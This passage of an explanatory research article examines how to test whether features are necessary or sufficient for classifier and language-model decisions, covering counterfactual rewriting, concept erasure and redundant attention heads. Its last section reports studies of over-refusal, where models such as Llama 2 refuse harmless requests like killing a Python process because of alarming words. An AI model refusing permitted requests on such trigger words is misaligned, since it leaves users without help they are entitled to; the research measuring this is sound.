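The classifiers with the lowest and highest necessity scores fit the prediction. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest scores and flagged the most posts of every kind, while the Reddit hate classifier had the highest and flagged almost nothing. The classifiers in between fit less closely. The Davidson and Reddit abuse classifiers had nearly equal necessity scores, but one flagged 28% of the insults to individuals and the other 61%.

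Not all of these flags are errors, because a classifier trained to detect abuse should arguably flag "You make me sick". Only the insults to objects are clear mistakes for all six classifiers. For the same reason, we should expect group names to be less necessary for abuse than for hate, and they were in every comparison but one of the six, "women" in the Davidson classifiers.

SHAP and LIME, two popular explanation methods, give each word a single importance score. SHAP averages the effect of including the word over many combinations of the other words. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. For the two group names, the correlation with false alarms on harmless statements is 0.76 for SHAP scores, 0.62 for LIME scores and 0.95 for sufficiency.

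SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in the Founta (0.39) and Davidson (0.37) abuse classifiers, yet the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless statements about Muslims and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. LIME gave the word slightly negative importance in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78% of these statements. Neither method is meant to predict this error, but a single score can't show whether a word matters because it is necessary for the classifier's prediction or because it is sufficient.

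### What to put in the gap

Deleting a word or replacing it with a special mask token is simpler than having a language model fill the gap, but the classifier may never have seen such broken text in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this problem with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token and comparing the two outputs. The model never learned from data how to handle a lone mask token, so its output for that token depends largely on its starting weights and other arbitrary details of training. The importance score therefore depends on them too.

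Hase and colleagues suggest adding to the training data examples with most of their words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets, a reasonable loss for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. The method doesn't help an auditor with a finished classifier, because retraining would produce a different one.

Natural replacements can also fail when they repeat the original word. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word and averages the results. BERT gave "stepping" a 98% probability of being the missing word before "stone" in a film review, so the method mostly replaced "stepping" with itself and assigned it almost no importance. It still did so after the researchers randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer. Balkır and colleagues noticed the same weakness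 in BERT, which is one reason they chose a model that fills gaps with varied phrases.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that replacing a single word using BERT was better than deleting it. An earlier study had reported an advantage, but its test also used BERT to replace words. When the test deleted words instead, the BERT method came last. Natural replacements did help on some tests when many words changed at once, as happens when we measure sufficiency.

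Balkır and colleagues repeated their experiment with mask tokens. Necessity fell in all 12 cases, in one from 0.54 to 0.19. Perhaps a classifier still labels "I hate [mask]" as hateful, but not "I hate surprises". Sufficiency changed by no more than 0.01, which is odd because the sufficiency test often replaces most of the sentence. The ranking of the classifiers stayed roughly the same, but a necessity score means little unless we know what replaced the word.

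The choice of replacement text still matters for recent models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, language models rated the risk of prompts from 1 to 5 and named the features that had influenced the rating most. Replacing the passage containing the feature named first with one about a different kind of risk changed the rating in 71% of trials, compared with 31% when the new passage was about the same kind of risk. The 31% serves as a baseline for how often the rating changes when the feature is still there.

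Asking a language model which features were enough for its answer can give a different result from testing those features. The models in that study named jailbreak attempts (instructions meant to get around a model's safety rules) more often than any other risk, but harmful requests scored higher on both necessity and sufficiency.

### Finding patterns that nobody suspected

All of these tests need someone to suspect a feature first. UNMASK, the method by Ravuru and Srivastava, also searches for the features. It has four stages:

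1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any input.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that predict a label, and checks them again on data it set aside.
3. A screen looks at inputs whose label contradicts the pattern, and asks whether the classifier predicts the pattern's label more often there than it does when the pattern is absent.
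4. GPT-4o rewrites inputs to remove the pattern without changing the label, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the pattern's label falls.

The third stage compares harmless posts that contain an emotion word with harmless posts that don't, as described earlier. This comparison alone can't establish a cause.

In the fourth stage, the code from the first stage checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, which doesn't see the intended label, judges whether the label has stayed the same. Ravuru and Srivastava count a classifier as using a pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

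They applied UNMASK to the sentence pairs in MNLI. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the statistical filter selected 10. All 10 passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. After the rewriting stage, 9 remained for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. Five of the patterns are shown here, with the falls for BERT:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
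| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence has a negation word | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| The sentences have opposite absolutes ("all", "nothing") | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

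The last row is weak evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation. The pattern is rare, so the test had only 27 pairs of original and edited text, compared with 421 for negation words. The fall for BERT was almost as large as the one for negation, but an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the test's significance level would take about 120 pairs. Nobody has shown that BERT uses this pattern, but it may still use it.

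The three patterns that only BERT used are better evidence. Both models received the same edits, and RoBERTa's average response to these patterns was below the 3-point threshold.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain the models. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the challenge set with high word overlap, rose from 52% to 65%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point. For a classifier of toxic comments, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and identity group rose from 59% to 72%, about the same as an earlier method that used groups labelled by hand. The search for patterns was clearly useful, but the benefit of the rewriting stage is harder to see. Leaving out the one pattern that had failed a stricter version of that stage improved the result for toxic comments by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

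### Changes that come with the edit

A rewrite can accidentally change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that 94 kept their label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The other five MNLI edits softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Even a few such errors matter because the measured effects are small. If 10% of the edits change the label, and a model correctly lowers the original label's probability by 80 points in those cases, the average falls by 8 points even if the model never used the pattern. Such errors can't easily explain the patterns that only BERT used, since RoBERTa was tested on the same edits and its predictions should have changed too. But they may account for part of the effect of the six patterns that both models used.

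When several patterns occurred in one input, GPT-4o removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured fall in probability as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. This limit may not hold, because negation words push a model towards "contradicts" and shared words push it towards "follows", so removing both could leave the probability unchanged.

The stricter test, which removes one pattern and keeps the others, was also run on the toxic comments. All 10 patterns had passed when removed together, with average falls of 24 to 67 points for BERT, but interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT when removed alone.

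Language models also make changes that nobody requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a model that scores the quality of film reviews. Whether a review starts with a vowel shouldn't affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, one of which scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that review to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the typos caused the difference.

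The researchers solve this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review so that it started with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos. As they added more typos across the experiment, the estimates from one rewrite moved steadily away from zero, while the estimates from two rewrites stayed close to it.

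The method works if the unrequested changes are the same whether the feature is being added or removed, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition. Removing disgust from a post may not, since a language model might soften the whole post when it takes the emotion out and sharpen it when it puts the emotion back. The second condition fails for a yes-or-no flag, because a small change can flip the flag only when the post is near the threshold, so it would be better to apply the method to the classifier's scores.

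The correct edit isn't always clear. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write job applications, medical posts and interviews with nurses from lists of attributes, with explicit rules for how one attribute affects another. To create a correct counterfactual, they changed one attribute, updated the others according to the rules, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and outline. They then tested several ways of estimating how such changes affect a classifier. Estimates from texts edited by a language model agreed with the true order of the effects only 49% of the time. The best method, which was to find a similar existing text with the other value of the attribute, gave estimates that agreed 74% of the time.

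Earlier research on restaurant reviews, which used human edits as the standard, had found the reverse. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits but bad at reproducing the process that generated the text. In their job applications, for example, changing an applicant's gender also affects education and work experience, and the editing model has to infer how. This weakness is serious in an audit of discrimination but matters less in a test that changes only an emotion word.

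### The same meaning in different words

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT classifiers of film reviews. The statistical filter found patterns such as the presence of "stupid" or "terrible", and 13 occurred often enough to test. Removing them lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of 0.3 points in one dataset and 0.7 in the other. By UNMASK's standard, the classifiers used none of these patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right answer because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. They add that the models have "learned to ignore" these correlations.

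The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the result shows only that the classifiers don't depend on the particular words that were replaced. Each rewrite had to keep the review's sentiment, so a "stupid" film might become one that insults the viewer's intelligence. A crude classifier that labelled a review negative whenever it contained any expression of dislike would give the same answer before and after, and so pass the test, but it would still misclassify "I expected a terrible film and loved it".

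UNMASK's own example for negation has the same limit. The original second sentence says of pagodas that "no one knows this construction style", and the rewrite says the style "is unknown". The rewrite no longer matches the pattern because the pattern's list of negation words includes "no" but not "unknown". The sentence is as negative as before, so any change in the prediction comes from the wording, not from negation as a concept.

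An edit that keeps the label can still expose a fault in the model. When GPT-4o rewrote toxic comments without words like "idiot" and "stupid", BERT's probability for "toxic" fell by about 67 points, even though the comments were supposed to remain toxic. Some of the drop may be due to other patterns that GPT-4o also removed. But the result suggests that BERT relies heavily on explicit insults and would miss many toxic comments that have none. It provides little evidence about whether an insult alone is enough for BERT to predict "toxic".

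Rewording doesn't show how much a classifier relies on the concept behind the words, either. Ravuru and Srivastava also removed the information about the sentiment patterns from BERT's internal representation, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 72%.

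## Testing necessity by removing a concept from the network

Ravuru and Srivastava's last experiment suggests another way to test necessity, by deleting the concept from the network's activations and leaving the text unchanged. If the predictions change, the concept seems to have been necessary. This test doesn't require choosing which words to replace, and the deletion should cover every way of expressing the concept, including phrases that no word list contains.

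### Readable but unused

A probe shows whether a concept can be read from a network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. Later layers may ignore what the probe finds, just as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed each of six linguistic properties from BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. How much worse BERT's predictions became was almost unrelated to how well a probe could read the property (a rank correlation of 0.09), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

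### Amnesic probing

Their method has six steps:

1. Run text through the network and record the activations for each word, along with the property of interest, such as whether the word is a noun.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
3. Remove the direction that the probe uses. For a yes-or-no property and a direction w of length 1, the new activations are h′ = h − (h · w)w.
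4. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too. Continue until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and compare its predictions with the original ones.
6. Repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen directions.

Steps 2 to 4 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), because a probe's nullspace is the set of directions it ignores. Step 6 is necessary because almost any damage to the activations makes predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT's last layer with the words visible, where it originally predicted 94% of them correctly:

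| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

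The probe could tell fairly well where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer. The result for grammatical role provides little evidence, because removing any 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations destroys nearly all the information in them.

Another control gives the correct property back to the network and retrains the final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. Accuracy recovered to at least 93% for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 74%, so removing grammatical role probably destroyed other information.

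### A smaller edit

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a way to remove a concept with much less damage. They proved that no linear classifier can beat guessing if and only if inputs with and without the concept have the same average activations. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so equal averages give both groups the same average score. Any variation around that average only increases the training loss, so the classifier does best by giving every input the same score.

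LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. Each point moves along the line that joins the two averages. To remove 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, LEACE eliminated 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP eliminated 360 and still left some of the information readable.

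Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original tests with both methods. The table gives word accuracy after removing the property, with the result for random directions in brackets:

| Property | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 9% (5%) | 87% (94%) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 15% (5%) | 71% (94%) |
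| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73% (90%) | 90% (94%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so those tests gave no evidence that BERT used the property. With LEACE, removing the property did more harm than random removal in all three. But the loss for grammatical role was only 7 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original study. These are single runs, but that gap is far too large to be noise.

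The choice of removal method also affects at which layer a concept seems to matter most. Belrose and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

### When the concept goes with the label

Even a minimal edit can damage a classifier that doesn't use the concept. If the writers' hostility explains the whole correlation in the earlier table of 10,000 posts, then emotion words never affect the label. A classifier for these posts might have a layer that produces two numbers: a, which is 1 for abusive posts and −1 for harmless ones, and e, which is 1 for posts with an emotion word and −1 for the rest. The classifier ignores e and flags a post when a is above 0.5, so it is always right.

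The average of (a, e) is (0.6, 1) for posts with an emotion word and (−0.6, −1) for the others. To make these averages equal, LEACE sets e to 0 and subtracts 0.6e from a:

| Posts | a before | a after |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive, with emotion word (4,000) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Abusive, without (1,000) | 1 | 1.6 |
| Harmless, with emotion word (1,000) | −1 | −1.6 |
| Harmless, without (4,000) | −1 | −0.4 |

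The classifier now misses 4,000 abusive posts, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. A threshold of 0 would have avoided the errors in this example, but real activations are more spread out, so the two classes would overlap.

Neither control would expose the mistake, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the classifier had needed emotion words. In a layer with hundreds of other dimensions, removing a random direction would hardly change a. Giving e back and retraining the final step would restore perfect accuracy, because adding 0.6e to the new value of a recovers the old value.

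Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP has a similar problem, because its probes can use features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The training they analyse chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, and adding a correlated task feature can widen that gap. In their experiments, INLP removed more of the task's features as the correlation grew, until the classifier did no better than chance.

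In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that no edit fully avoids the conflict. Suppose an edit removes all linear traces of emotion words within each label, so that abusive posts average m₁ and harmless posts average m₀, whether or not they contain such a word. Posts with an emotion word then average 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀, and the others average 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀, a difference of 0.6(m₁ − m₀). Removing the concept across all posts requires that difference to be zero, but then m₁ equals m₀ and no linear classifier can detect abuse either.

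He and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to equalise the averages only within each label. In the example, this sets e to 0, leaves a unchanged and correctly shows that the classifier doesn't use e. They designed the method to protect private information in medical images, but it seems better suited than ordinary LEACE to testing a classifier. On chest X-rays, where having a chest tube correlates strongly with the diagnosis, it avoided most of the damage that LEACE did to the diagnosis.

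### A drop without a fault

Joshi and colleagues reduced this problem by running a removal experiment on data in which the feature and the label were uncorrelated. They trained RoBERTa on balanced sentence pairs, applied INLP to its final representation, and trained new linear classifiers on the original task as the removal progressed. They compared word overlap, which has a high PN, with the double exclamation mark, which has a PN of zero.

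After about 300 rounds of removal, word overlap had become much harder to read from the representation. At the same point, accuracy fell sharply on the worst-affected group, pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Average accuracy over all pairs fell less. Joshi and colleagues explain that overlap combines with other features to determine the label, so removing it also removes the combinations. When negation was removed, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly. Removing the exclamation marks had no significant effect on accuracy.

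Three hundred rounds of INLP also remove a lot of information besides the target concept, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. But the contrast with the exclamation marks supports the explanation, and we should expect a drop whenever the label depends on the feature.

The drop in accuracy can even be the same for a perfect model and a crude one. Under the earlier rule, a post is abusive if it has an emotion word in the right context (A and X) or is abusive in some other way (Y). Half of the posts have A, 75% have X and 20% have Y, all independently. A perfect classifier that loses A can only guess on posts that have X but not Y. These are 60% of all posts, and half of them are abusive, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. The lookup classifier, which flags every post with an emotion word, falls from 80% to 50%. Both lose 30 points, although only the lookup classifier used a false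 rule.

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, use removal to improve a classifier rather than to test it. They train BERT so that the 128 or so numbers in its last layer vary as independently as possible, then retrain only the final weights. They set each number to zero in turn and compare the probability of the correct label before and after. These probabilities give a lower bound on the number's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), and the retraining favours weights that raise these bounds. They also give more weight to the kinds of example the model had misclassified.

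On a dataset of online comments, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 57% with ordinary training to 71% with the full method. Much of that gain may come from steps other than the PNS step. On Yelp reviews, adding the PNS step to the rest of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 87.0% to 88.7% in a single run.

The bound is also questionable. If p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the correct label with and without the feature, Tian and Pearl's lower bound is p₁ − p₀. Zhou and Zhu print p₁ − (1 − p₀) instead. With p₁ = 0.9, a feature whose removal changes nothing (p₀ = 0.9) then scores 0.8, while one whose removal lowers the probability to 0.2 scores only 0.1. If they trained with this formula, they rewarded predictions that stay correct when any one feature is removed, which is the opposite of necessity. Even the correct bound would measure how much the model relies on a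 feature, so a shortcut could score as highly as a real cause of the label.

### When removal changes nothing

If removing a property has only a small effect, Elazar and colleagues conclude that the property isn't a significant part of how the model solves the task. This inference can fail if the edit removed only the linear traces of the property. Suppose a concept is present when two activations match (both 1 or both −1) and absent when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activations are (0, 0) whether or not the concept is present. LEACE therefore changes nothing and a linear probe finds nothing, but the next layer can still compute whether the two activations match.

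BERT may be able to recover a concept after it is removed from one layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Belrose and colleagues responded to this kind of problem by applying LEACE to every layer in turn. In the language model LLaMA 7B, removing parts of speech this way raised the average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts tokens only from how common they are. Belrose and colleagues suspect that removing nonlinear traces without wider damage is infeasible in general.

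Redundancy is a problem even for a perfect eraser. Imagine a classifier that flags any post with an emotion word or a slur. Of 1,000 flagged posts, 900 contain both, 50 contain only an emotion word and 50 contain only a slur:

| Concept removed | Flags that disappear |
|---|---|
| Emotion words | 50 |
| Slurs | 50 |
| Both | 1,000 |

Each concept looks almost unnecessary, because removing it changes only 5% of the flags. Yet either one is enough by itself for the classifier to flag a post. Adding an emotion word to a post with neither concept always produces a flag, so PS is 1. A removal test can therefore miss the kind of false rule an auditor is looking for.

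Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the firing squad with two perfect marksmen is an example. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that neural network research inherits the problem from the counterfactual theory of causation, because researchers who disable one part at a time will miss redundant causes. Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause acts first and the other would have taken over if the first had failed.

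Mueller also notes that redundant causes in a network usually add up, which makes them easier to find. If the classifier added 3 to the logit for each concept present and then subtracted 2, a post with both concepts would have a logit of 4. Removing one concept would lower the logit to 1, but the classifier would still flag the post. Measuring logits instead of flags would reveal the dependence, unless the network's response had levelled off. When Mueller wrote, no one had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

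Preemption seemed better established. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary" with the help of three attention heads, which carry information between words. Disabling all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original margin of 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Disabling these backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

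A completely inactive backup head can look like an irrelevant one while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of disabling each head grows once the main heads are removed. This separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that tested only the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They weakened the main signal in steps while four language models judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should stay at its usual level until the signal has weakened past some threshold, but the parts they measured changed roughly linearly. Most had been counteracting the main signal all along, and did so less as it weakened. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example behaved the same way. On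 either account, the small change in the output understates what the disabled heads had contributed.

Removing a whole concept avoids some of the redundancy that can hide the effect of removing a single unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a network in which disabling a single unit changed almost nothing because many units carried the same feature. Removing the feature's direction removes it from all of those units at once, but this doesn't help when different concepts are redundant with each other, such as emotion words and slurs.

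Removing several concepts together can also mislead, because if two of them push the output in opposite directions, removing both may leave it unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore calls parts of a network unimportant only if the output stays the same whichever combination of them is removed. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so in practice researchers can test only some of them.

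Mueller recommends adding a signal where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) did both with models that answer questions about images. In one test, the models had to name a capital city, and the researchers edited the part of the activations that represented the country. Inserting this part into a run with only a grey image recovered about 85% of the answers, but it was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases. In roughly 70% of cases, it was sufficient but not necessary, since removing it from the original run left the answer intact.

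## Trigger words, refusals and reward scores in language models

Large language models do much more than flag abusive posts, and some of their other errors look like false sufficiency too. A model may refuse a harmless request because it contains the word "kill", flag a post that quotes an insult in order to object to it, or give an answer a high score because it is long. Researchers who study these errors rarely use the word "sufficiency". They write of "lexical overfitting", "lexical biases" or "length bias", but in each case they ask whether a feature is enough for the model's decision when it should not be:

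| Behaviour | Feature | Model's decision | What the decision should depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An alarming word in a request | Refuse | Whether an answer would help someone do harm |
| Moderation | Hateful words in a post | Flag | Whether the writer endorses them |
| Scoring answers | Length or list formatting | Prefer the answer | Whether the answer is better |

### Refusing to kill a process

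*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a challenge set for refusals, with 250 harmless questions of ten types. Some use an alarming word in another sense ("kill a Python process"), some aim it at a harmless target ("gut a fish"), and some place it in a game or a sport. The researchers then made the smallest edits that would make these questions harmful, such as "kill a person". There are only 200 harmful questions because some serve as the contrast for two harmless ones.

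In late 2023, the models fully or partially refused these shares of the questions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

| Model | Harmless questions | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |
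| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36% |

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models often follow simple rules such as "killing, therefore refuse". No model followed such a rule strictly, since all of them refused harmful questions far more often than harmless ones. But Llama 2 with its original system prompt came close on questions set in a safe context such as a game, fully refusing 24 of 25 and partly refusing the last. Its refusals often mentioned the context. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, for example, it declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". MiniMax made a similar mistake with quoted hate speech.

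XSTest measures sufficiency, because it keeps the alarming wording and changes the request. It has no harmless questions without such wording, so we can't subtract the rate at which a model refuses ordinary questions. It also doesn't show whether any single word causes a refusal, or which one. Thirteen of GPT-4's 16 full refusals were in response to questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

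The labels are the researchers' own judgements of what a model should answer, and a developer could reasonably disagree with some of them. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a model which helps with anything set "in a video game" is easy to misuse.

### Refusals in current models

Two years later, refusal rates varied widely between models. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended XSTest to 340 harmless prompts and marked the word in each that might cause a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, but DeepSeek-Coder refused 21.1% and Qwen2-VL, which also reads images, refused 27.4%. Even Qwen2-VL answered all 25 requests for definitions and similar facts, including one about the composition of sarin gas. But it refused 40% of the prompts that applied a violent verb to a harmless target, such as how to "strangle" a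 tangle of Christmas lights.

The latest models almost never fail XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put its harmless questions to six models in August 2026, along with prompts from newer collections. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while HarmBench consists of harmful requests. The models wrote refusals to these shares of the prompts:

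| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

A model can pass XSTest and still refuse almost half of a harder set of harmless prompts. XSTest's questions are short and simple, and because they have been public since 2023, developers may have trained on them or on similar examples. The harder collections measure false refusals without holding any word fixed, so they don't test whether a particular word is sufficient to trigger a refusal. Jordan also relied on the collections' own labels, and some of the refusals may be defensible.

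The figures for Opus 5 exclude prompts blocked by a separate classifier that the provider runs. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts before or during the model's answer. The model itself refused another 6.2%, so the total was 23.6%, almost three quarters of it due to the classifier. Someone who saw only that total might wrongly attribute the classifier's refusals to a false rule in Opus 5. The classifier also blocked 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts, which helps explain why Opus 5 seems so permissive in the last column.

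A common shortcut for counting refusals itself relies on a false rule, that every answer opening with a phrase like "I'm sorry" is a refusal. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, this method counted its answer as a refusal because the answer began with condolences. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Across all of Jordan's prompts, a similar method put its refusal rate at 32.8%, while two language models that judged the full answers put it at 20.9%.

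### Adding and replacing single words

We have to change a word to find out whether it causes a refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this with eight open models in *Which Words a Model Fears*. For one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, they scanned 71,583 words and picked the ten that moved the model's internal state furthest in a direction associated with refusal. These were mostly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes. They added each word to the end of 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words.

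This is close to a direct estimate of PS, because nearly all the original prompts lacked the word and were not refused. Even the ten words that seemed most likely to trigger refusals therefore had a PS of about 0.4. Most words that sound alarming would presumably score lower. In the same scan, "bomb" ranked only at the 70th percentile.

The estimate assumes that a harmless request stays harmless when a slur is added to the end. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. That is an error if the word is there by accident, but a person might also hesitate over a request that ended in a term for a sexual crime.

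Zhang and colleagues tested necessity on harmless prompts that a model refused. In each prompt, they replaced the word that seemed to influence the model most with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with at most 2 points when they replaced an unimportant word. The modest fall suggests that many refusals have other causes or several causes at once. As with UNMASK's rewrites, replacing a word with a synonym tests only whether the refusal depends on the wording.

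Some of those other causes may not look alarming. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the wording in harmful training examples that isn't openly harmful. In the model's internal representations, the harmless prompts it refused were closer to this wording than the ones it answered. Closeness alone doesn't show that the wording causes refusals, but Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence. When they deleted phrases such as "what steps" or "without getting caught" from 57 harmless prompts, refusals fell by 4 to 50 points. But deleting a phrase also changes the request, so part of the fall may be justified.

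### Quoting hate in order to answer it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. People who argue against hate or misinformation often have to mention what they oppose. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on pairs of texts, each made up of a harmful statement and a reply that challenges it. This table gives the share of each that four of the classifiers flagged, with GPT-4 listed once for each task:

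| Classifier | Task | Replies flagged | Harmful statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hate | 9% | 80% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | Hate | 20% | 63% |
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | Hate | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | Misinformation | 10% | 92% |
| RoBERTa, trained on fake news | Misinformation | 98% | 95% |

HateBERT could not separate the two groups at all. Its 24% is only slightly worse than Perspective's 20%, but it flagged even fewer of the hateful statements. The RoBERTa classifier flagged nearly everything. GPT-4 in 2024 separated the groups well, so hateful or false wording was far from sufficient to make it flag a statement.

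This test measures sufficiency against a label that depends on the writer's purpose, but it controls wording less strictly than HateCheck does. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged only 3.4 words. A classifier may therefore have passed a reply because its wording was milder, not because it detected that the reply only mentioned the offensive claim. The results for replies with quotation marks, which tend to repeat harsher language, support this. GPT-4 flagged 25% of them as misinformation, compared with 10% of the others. For hate, the figures were 29% and 7%, but judging by the percentages, only about seven of those replies appear to have had quotation marks.

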